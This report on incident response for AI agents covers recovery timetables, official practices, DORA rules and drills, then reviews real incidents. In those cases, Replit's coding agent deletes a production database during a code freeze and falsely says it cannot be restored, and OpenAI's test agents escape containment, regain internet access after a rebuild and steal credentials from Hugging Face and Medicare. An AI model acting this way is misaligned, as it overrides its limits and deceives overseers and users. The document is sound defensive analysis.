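To show that the rate of incorrect refunds is below 1 in 10,000, or about $69 a day in losses, the shop needs a random sample of nearly 30,000 refunds, all correct. If staff check one refund in ten, this takes a little over 17 days and about four full-time reviewers. An owner who finds this excessive can accept a higher rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 correct refunds, which staff could check in under two days.

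Two days is also too short because the poisoned note in the earlier example worked unnoticed for 72 hours, and checks that end sooner could miss a second one like it. Whatever the sample size, the checks should run longer than any failure is known to have stayed hidden at the shop. An attacker may also wait for the checks to end, which is a good argument for keeping the spending cap permanently. The shop can treat the agents as trusted without giving them back all their old authority.

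### The October 2026 key practices

The most relevant official advice in the United States is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It groups ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *AI Incident Response* (2026), instead combines containment, eradication and recovery in one phase.

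The recovery stage consists of one practice, which is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity. Strengthening is the more demanding part, because the agents have already got past the old limits and restoring them is not enough. The shop might lower the cap on refunds to unfamiliar cards or put a gateway in front of the order database. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the agencies also want company executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. That suits a laboratory testing a powerful new model, but the shop also needs a named deputy so that an overnight restart isn't delayed.

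The practices are voluntary and use the term "super intelligence" (SI), which Johnson says the government now prefers for AI. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they especially concern models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, so a shop with customer-support agents is at most marginally within their scope.

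They also leave out the shop's most likely attack. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. According to a footnote, actions resulting from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed, so they aren't treated as the primary cause of a control incident. If the shop's agents paid the same refunds without any attacker, the incident could qualify. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

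The exclusion makes sense for agencies concerned with agents that act on their own, but the shop can apply the recovery practice in both cases.

Several preparation practices would shorten the timetable. Single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after a task, leaves fewer places for hostile content to survive and makes rebuilding routine. The agencies also recommend mapping in advance the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, which gives staff a list to check when they look for the cause. Johnson also reports a caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor agents. The shop should therefore judge its 299 trials by what the test payment service recorded and have people read at least the doubtful conversations.

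### Binding rules in finance

Retailers rarely face a legal deadline for restoring a support service, but financial firms have binding recovery rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment firms and many others. It sets no single recovery time but requires each firm to set an RTO and an RPO for each function, taking into account whether it is "critical or important". That definition includes functions whose defective performance would seriously impair the firm's regulatory compliance, so it can cover an agent that is running but paying the wrong people.

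If a bank used the shop's agents for a critical function, DORA would require it to test its continuity plans, including for cyberattacks, at least once a year and after substantive changes to the systems behind the function. If the bank restored backups on its own systems, those systems would have to be physically and logically separate from the source system. It would also have to check and reconcile the restored data. The bank would remain fully responsible even if it rented the model, and its contract would have to require the provider to help with a related incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand.

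DORA has no separate rules for AI agents, and it is unclear when a new model version counts as a substantive change. Leach treats any change a provider makes to a model's behaviour as a production change that should trigger evaluation, which is the safer reading for a bank.

Market infrastructures, such as clearing houses and settlement systems, face stricter recovery rules. The international *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012) call for critical systems to be able to resume within two hours of a disruption and for settlement to finish the same day. EU rules under DORA set a two-hour maximum recovery time for a clearing house's critical functions. Trading venues must be able to resume in about two hours with almost no data loss.

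An agent recovering on the shop's timetable could not meet this two-hour deadline. Validation and staged return alone take two hours, and even the faster 200-minute recovery is 80 minutes too slow. However, the deadline applies to the function, which the clearing house can perform another way. If an agent calculates how much collateral members owe, conventional software or trained staff must be able to take over within two hours. The agent can then stay off for as long as validation takes. In effect, the legal deadline applies to the time needed to reach a safe degraded mode, provided that this mode performs the whole critical function.

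Recovering data is harder. DORA requires a clearing house's recovery plans to let it recover all transactions as they stood at the time of the disruption. A clean backup from before a hidden attack, like the shop's 78-hour-old one, lacks any later transactions, so the clearing house also needs a record of its members' trades that the agent can't alter.

The regulators have also faced the choice between speed and validation. Their 2016 guidance on cyber resilience still requires market infrastructures to be able to resume within two hours, but tells them to use judgement in doing so, to avoid increasing the risk to themselves or others. A clearing house may therefore have reason to wait longer if it can't trust its data.

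### A full restoration drill

A recovery timetable is a guess until the organization has carried it out. Published research provides few figures to base one on, and *Clawed and Dangerous* classed only two of the 50 papers it reviewed as operations papers. A revocation drill covers the first few minutes of the timetable, while a full restoration drill continues until the agents are working again.

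The shop runs the drill on a complete copy of its system, with test customers and a dummy payment service. A few days beforehand, an organiser who won't take part in the response plants a harmless false note, as in the smaller test of data recovery. On the day, the agents start paying dummy refunds to an unfamiliar card. The responders know only that a drill will take place that week.

They then actually carry out every step: blocking refunds, handing urgent cases to staff, copying evidence, choosing a backup, replacing credentials, rebuilding, running all 299 trials and returning the agents in stages. Skipping the tedious steps defeats the purpose, because their estimates are the least reliable. Leach reports that several security chiefs did not learn that some AI services could not stop immediately, and needed a series of isolation steps, until they tested a kill switch.

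The organiser also adds complications, such as the newest clean backup failing to load or the person who can approve new payment keys being unreachable. Leach suggests an exercise that combines a silent model failure, a supplier problem and a decision to suspend the agents' autonomy. In the shop's exercise, the model provider could withdraw the old model version at minute 100, and the team would then have to validate a new one or keep the agents off.

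The organiser records the following results and compares each with a limit set beforehand:

- the time to a safe degraded mode and to restored function
- the dummy refunds paid before containment, and any paid twice afterwards
- the legitimate data lost
- any old credential that still works
- any trace of the planted note that remains

An afternoon drill is too short to measure the time to trusted function. The organiser can instead keep a second planted note secret and see whether the extra checks find it in the following weeks.

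A drill fails if the note is still in place after the restart, even if the restart met the 4-hour target. If the restart removes the note but takes 5 hours, that mainly means the timetable is wrong. The shop should plan around its slowest recent result rather than its average, and repeat the drill at least once a year and after any major change to the model, the tools or the agents' permissions. Between full drills, it can rehearse single steps, starting with the one that overran the most.

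## What recorded incidents show

The organiser of a drill knows when the attack began, but after a real incident staff have to work this out from logs. Outsiders learn only the times that the companies involved choose to publish. For a few incidents in 2025 and 2026, those companies published enough to show roughly how long each stage took.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a customer's website. It held tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

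Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives most of the dates. Mandiant, a security firm that Salesloft hired, traced the intrusion back to March 22. The thefts from Salesforce ran from August 8 to August 18. Salesloft detected a problem and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on August 20. That was 151 days after the attacker got in and 12 days after the first theft.

The first revocation was too narrow. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, Mandiant confirmed on August 28 that the attacker had also abused tokens for Drift's email product, and Google revoked those tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves. Revoking access across the whole incident therefore took at least eight days, and outsiders cannot tell when it was complete.

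Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published the most precise timeline. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on August 12, explored it over the next few days, and copied the text of its support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds on August 17. Salesloft revoked Drift's access three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the breach three days after that.

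A faster revocation on August 20 would have saved none of this data. To interrupt the copying, someone would have had to detect it, decide to revoke the token and do so within 202 seconds. None of the deleted Google keys in Leon's trials stopped working that quickly. If Salesloft had noticed the first thefts within three days, however, it could have revoked the tokens before the attacker entered Cloudflare's account. A limit on bulk exports might also have helped, in the same way as the shop's spending cap.

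Revocation mattered more for the secrets inside the stolen data, because customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all between August 26 and 29. The attacker had held those tokens for at least nine days. By luck, the delay probably did no harm, since Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used them.

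### A degraded mode that Salesforce imposed

On August 28, Salesforce cut its connections to all of Salesloft's products as a precaution, although investigators had found no sign of misuse outside Drift. Sales staff using Salesloft could still make calls, send emails, book meetings and import contacts from files. Most of Salesloft's AI agents kept working with the last data they had received, but the forecasting tools stopped working.

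Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a dated status log, shows that the main connection returned on September 7, after ten days. Customers then had to reconcile their records before the two systems could exchange data again, because the records in each had changed separately. The shop's timetable has no reconciliation step. It should allow time for one if staff will record refunds in a spreadsheet while the agents are off, because someone will have to merge that spreadsheet with the order database.

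Salesloft left Drift running for 16 days after detecting the problem, then took it offline on September 5 for 11 days. The chat and reporting functions came back first. Salesforce Ben reports that Salesforce kept Drift disconnected even after restoring the other products. Mandiant finished its work on September 30 and Salesloft closed the incident on October 29, so recovery took from 10 days to 10 weeks, depending on the definition. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker first got into its GitHub account.

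### Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, during a code freeze. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application, and no attacker was involved. Revoking the agent's access after the deletion could have prevented further damage but could not have restored the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll back databases. Both statements were wrong. LatestLY reproduces posts from July 18 in which Lemkin first reported the agent's claim and then said that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so it is unclear how much work it took. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback function which says that it covers database changes. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that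 users could restore a backup with one click.

The avoidable delay was the time Lemkin spent believing the agent's claim that the data couldn't be recovered, although he doesn't say in these posts how long that was. Staff should check the backup service directly, because an agent that has just failed is an unreliable source on what data survives. If the agent had been right, a quick response would have recovered nothing, so backups should be kept where no agent can delete them.

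Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also promised a postmortem. The posts don't show what time the deletion happened or whether Lemkin recovered every record.

### Vercel and Context.ai

An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, used a Vercel account to sign up for an AI office suite from Context.ai, a small company. The suite's agents could act in a user's other applications, and the employee granted the suite every permission it requested.

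According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its cloud systems in March 2026. It hired investigators, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the whole office suite. On April 19 it reported that the intruder had probably also stolen users' tokens before the shutdown, and had used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Context.ai learned this partly from Vercel, about a month after stopping the original attack.

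The longest known delay was in working out what the attacker had taken. If Context.ai had revoked every token the suite held when it shut the suite down, the stolen token would have stopped working. That would have protected Vercel unless the attacker had already used the token, and neither company's statement gives the date of first use. Of all these incidents, this one is the strongest evidence for revocation, but Context.ai needed to revoke more tokens rather than act a few minutes sooner.

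The attacker obtained some Vercel customers' environment variables, which are stored settings that often contain keys. Vercel (2026) disclosed the incident on April 19 and later found more affected accounts. It warned that deleting a project would not make its stolen secrets safe, since the keys might still open other systems. It declared the incident closed on October 16, 180 days after disclosure. In its bulletin, Vercel reported no outage and gave no times for detection, decision or revocation. Trend Micro (2026) cites a publicly reported leaked-credential alert from before the disclosure, and treats the delay between detecting a breach and notifying customers as a major risk.

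### Hugging Face and OpenAI

During OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills in July 2026, agents running those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. This is the best-documented case because both companies have published accounts.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last action at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Detecting the intrusion, deciding what to do and cutting off access therefore took nearly 58 hours in total.

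Recognising the attack took much of that time. Several security tools had raised alerts, but neither staff nor software gave them a high enough priority or connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

How much a faster cut-off would have helped depends on what it was meant to protect. The agents shared the first stolen production credentials 26 minutes after the first breach, so only a response within those 26 minutes could have prevented that. They downloaded private source code about 44 hours after the breach, and a response on the Saturday or Sunday would have prevented it. Revoking a single credential would probably not have been enough, because the agents kept finding others.

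Hugging Face reported no tampering with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials, but its disclosure gives no completion time for either job. It also ran into the problem SANS had raised about model providers. When staff sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours and say it would usually take days.

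OpenAI had three earlier or later chances to respond, and they went differently:

- **June 27.** Responders investigated the alert mentioned earlier and linked it to a test. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **July 5.** After an outage late on July 4, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early on July 6. Tests resumed on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again.
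- **July 19.** A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

In June the alert worked, and the failure was the decision to let the test continue. Stopping the test might not have been enough, however, because the agents found another way out even after OpenAI revoked access and rebuilt following the July 4 outage. OpenAI had restored the service before it understood everything the agents could do, which illustrates the risk of resuming before validation.

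A quicker decision on July 19 would probably have limited the damage inside OpenAI, because agents read 956 stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. The shop's duty manager, who takes 2 minutes to decide, would have had ample time. Stopping everything took much longer than giving the first order. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by July 23, then found another copy and stopped it on July 29.

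The delay made no difference to the Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI learned from this exchange that its own agents were behind the breach. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI (2026) also acknowledges that Hugging Face had begun containment before the two companies connected.

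### When nobody tells the affected party

*Agentic containment escapes* (Kennedy, 2026) lists Australia's Medicare statistics service among the other systems that OpenAI's agents entered, and says they gained access to unpublished information there. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that this happened in June and that the government was not told until September. The delay in telling the government was therefore between 63 and 121 days.

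The formula for the time available assumes that somebody can order a revocation. The Australian government might have spotted the access in its own logs, but until it did, or until OpenAI told it, it had no reason to revoke anything. Even a system that could revoke access in a second would have stayed idle throughout the northern summer. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so a faster response might not have prevented much harm in this case, but the government could not have known that in advance.

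Individual notices can also miss affected customers. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that the breach had affected it. It investigated after Salesloft's public disclosure and found that one email account had been open to the attacker. A prompt public statement, even an incomplete one, lets customers check their own systems while the supplier works out whom to contact. The shop should therefore subscribe to its suppliers' security notices as well as ask for prompt warnings in its contracts.

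### The observed times

The table uses the companies' own dates where they exist. "Not stated" means that the public statements described above don't give the figure.

| | Salesloft Drift | Replit | Vercel and Context.ai | Hugging Face | OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | Medicare statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect | 151 days from entry, 12 from first theft | Not stated | About a month from Context.ai's first response to learning of the token theft | Under 58 hours | 11 days from renewed internet access | 2 to 4 months until notified |
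| Time to decide | Same day | Not stated | Not stated | Within the same 58 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes | Not stated |
| Time to revoke or cut off | Same day for Salesforce, 8 days for email, unknown for API keys | Too late to matter | Not stated | Within the same 58 hours | 10 days from the alert to the last model copy | Not stated |
| Service kept running | Salesloft's calls, email and meetings | Not stated | Vercel reported no outage | Hugging Face reported no general outage | OpenAI's customer products | Not stated |
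| Data lost or exposed | Customer records and secrets | A production database, apparently recovered | Customers' stored settings | Credentials, internal data, source code | 956 secrets | Unpublished information |
| Time to restore | 10 days for the Salesforce link, 11 for Drift | Probably a day or less | 180 days from Vercel's disclosure to closure, while Context.ai's suite closed for good | Not stated | Test still off when OpenAI reported | Not stated |
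| Longest known delay | Detection | Believing the agent | Finding out what was stolen | Recognising the alerts | Detection | Notification |
| Would faster revocation have helped? | Not with the Salesforce data | No | Probably, if it had covered every token | Yes, for the source code | Yes, if ordered promptly | Not without earlier notice |
| Missing from the statements | How the attacker entered GitHub | Time of deletion, completeness of recovery | When the attacker first used the token | Time of detection | Full cost of the clean-up | How the agents' access ended |

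Faster revocation would shorten most of these delays only slightly. Replacing a one-hour token with a gateway that revokes access in 5 seconds would have cut the 12 days between the first Salesforce theft and Salesloft's response by about a third of one percent. The difference would have mattered more at OpenAI on July 19, where an extra hour would have lengthened the gap after the alert by almost a fifth. Faster token revocation is probably not the first thing to buy for an owner with slow alarms.

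### How far the evidence goes

These cases are a biased sample. A company that revokes a stolen token within a minute may have nothing to disclose, so incidents in which fast revocation worked are the least likely to become public. The table therefore can't show how often fast revocation works, only that many of the failures that became public had causes other than slow revocation.

The intervals are also hard to compare because they are measured from different events. For Drift, the time to detect is 151 days if measured from the first intrusion, or 12 days if measured from the first theft. For Cloudflare, it was 11 days from the attacker's first login to the supplier's warning. All three figures are correct, but averaging them with Hugging Face's 58 hours would not produce a meaningful number.

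Companies have corrected some of the dates they first published, and other dates conflict. Salesloft gives both August 26 and August 28 as the date it hired Mandiant. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets. Trend Micro also corrected its timeline of the Vercel breach. Early statements help in deciding what to revoke, but planners who want figures for a timetable should wait for later ones.

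The companies also choose what to include in their statements, with customers and lawsuits in mind. The two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion partly check each other, which makes them more credible than a single company's statement. None of the statements gives the recovery targets the company had set beforehand, so readers can't tell whether Drift's 11 days offline exceeded what its plan allowed.

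The cases provide little evidence about restoring data, because most of them were leaks and only Replit's involved a production database that had to be restored. None of the published accounts attributes the incident to a prompt injection, which is the shop's main scenario. Drift and Vercel were attacks with stolen tokens, and in the other cases the agents caused the damage without an attacker's instructions. No real case yet supports the 10 minutes that the shop allows for detecting and stopping a prompt injection.
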